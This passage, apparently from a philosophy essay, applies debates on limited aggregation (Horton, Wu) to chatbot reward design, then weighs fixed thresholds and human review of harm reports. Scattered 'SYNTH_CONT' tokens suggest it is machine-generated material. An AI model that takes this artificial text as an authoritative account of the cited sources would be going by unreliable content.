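Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, argues that no adequate form of limited aggregation exists. In his example, each of a huge number of buttons cures a stranger's headache but carries a tiny risk that somebody else will die. It seems right to press any one of them, just as it's right to drive out to buy someone aspirin. But pressing them all would cure a vast number of headaches and result in a death, a trade that limited aggregation forbids as a single choice.

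Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the same conflict arises without any risk. Wu's case involves saving the inhabitants of different islands on three successive days, and it has a close counterpart in three conversations about responses that affect different people:

| Conversation | Response P | Response Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 people gain 10 each | 6 people gain 4 each | Q |
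| Second | 12 people gain 4 each | 50 people gain 1 each | Q |
| Third | 100 people gain 1 each | 1 person gains 10 | Q |

The rule picks Q every time. Across the three conversations, one person gains 10, six gain 4 and fifty gain 1. If the chatbot had always given P, twice as many people would have gained each amount. Limited aggregation itself would favour P if it were applied to all three conversations together, as one choice.

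Wu distinguishes two ways of making a series of choices. On the Immediate Perspective, each choice depends only on the people it affects, so the chatbot gives Q three times. On the Planning Perspective, the chatbot looks for the best series as a whole, so it gives P three times. Wu argues that supporters of limited aggregation can defend either perspective but can't combine them, and that the same conflict arises outside their view. For example, someone torn between tea and coffee may stay torn when one of them comes with a dollar. She could reasonably choose tea over coffee with a dollar on Monday, then coffee over tea with a dollar on Tuesday. The opposite choices would have given her the same two drinks and two dollars.

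Horton objects to both perspectives. On the Immediate Perspective, it can be right to reach an outcome step by step but wrong to choose it all at once. On the Planning Perspective, what someone should do today can depend on whether her heart will fail before tomorrow's choice. Wu replies that each objection depends on assuming the other perspective.

A developer's position seems closer to the Planning Perspective, because she chooses a policy for many conversations at once and knows roughly what they will be about. But from that perspective, the right response in one conversation depends on what happens in the others, which no reward for a single conversation can capture, even if the model is given every available response. A policy that covers millions of people will also affect someone with a very strong claim. If that claim set the threshold for the whole policy, most of a chatbot's ordinary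 benefits would stop counting.

Repetition can also turn one person's small losses into a large one. Suppose a blind user's screen reader handles tables badly, and she loses 0.5 from each table in a chatbot's answers. That is too little to count when anyone on the other side has more than 2.5 at stake, but over a thousand conversations with one table each, she loses 500. Adding up her losses doesn't raise Taurek's worry about sums that nobody suffers, because she suffers all of them. Wu suggests that planning across choices may be more appropriate when they affect the same person repeatedly. To plan this way, developers would need to follow individuals over time, which they can't do from a set of separate comparisons.

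### Fixed thresholds and human review

A developer who finds limited aggregation attractive could settle for a cruder rule with a fixed threshold. Luptakova and Voorhoeve describe one that the Netherlands' Institute for Healthcare uses. Under this rule, a person who loses less than a tenth of a year of healthy life per year to an illness has no claim to public money that could go to life-saving treatment, whatever other patients need.

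A chatbot's reward could add up only stakes of 2 or more and use smaller ones to break ties. In the canteen, X would score 10, Y 20 and Z 0, so there would be no circle and an ordinary reward model could learn the scores. Because the scores are plain sums, the rule would also avoid the anchoring problem and Horton's dilemma. But the threshold is sharp, so one person with 2 at stake would outweigh a million people with 1.9 each, a result that limited aggregation rules out.

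Another option is to keep the existing reward and send strong objections to a human reviewer. Annotators and users could report that a response would leave somebody seriously worse off, and explain how. The developers would then hold that response back from training until someone had reviewed it. They might still override the objection, but they would do so knowingly.

False alarms would be the main drawback. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 responses would seriously harm someone, and that people report 90 of them. If they also object to 2 per cent of the harmless responses, reviewers receive about 2,000 false reports, and only about one report in 23 is genuine. If they objected to only 0.2 per cent of the harmless responses, nearly one report in three would be genuine.

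Requiring a second objector would reduce false alarms but disadvantage small groups. A random panel of five seldom includes even one person with a history of eating disorders, and if 2 per cent of people have such a history, only about one panel in 260 includes two. It would be better to ask the lone objector for details, or to recruit more people with the same history.

Exaggeration does less damage under review, where it mostly wastes a reviewer's time, than under the full rule, where one inflated stake can cancel many other people's claims. An organised group could still flood the system with objections. A limit on objections per person would restrain the group, but it would also block valid objections from anyone harmed by many responses. Asking objectors to describe a concrete effect, such as a relapse, gives reviewers something to check. Reviewers will sometimes dismiss a serious objection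 because they don't understand it, so developers should keep the rejected reports and follow up a sample to find out what happened to the people who made them.
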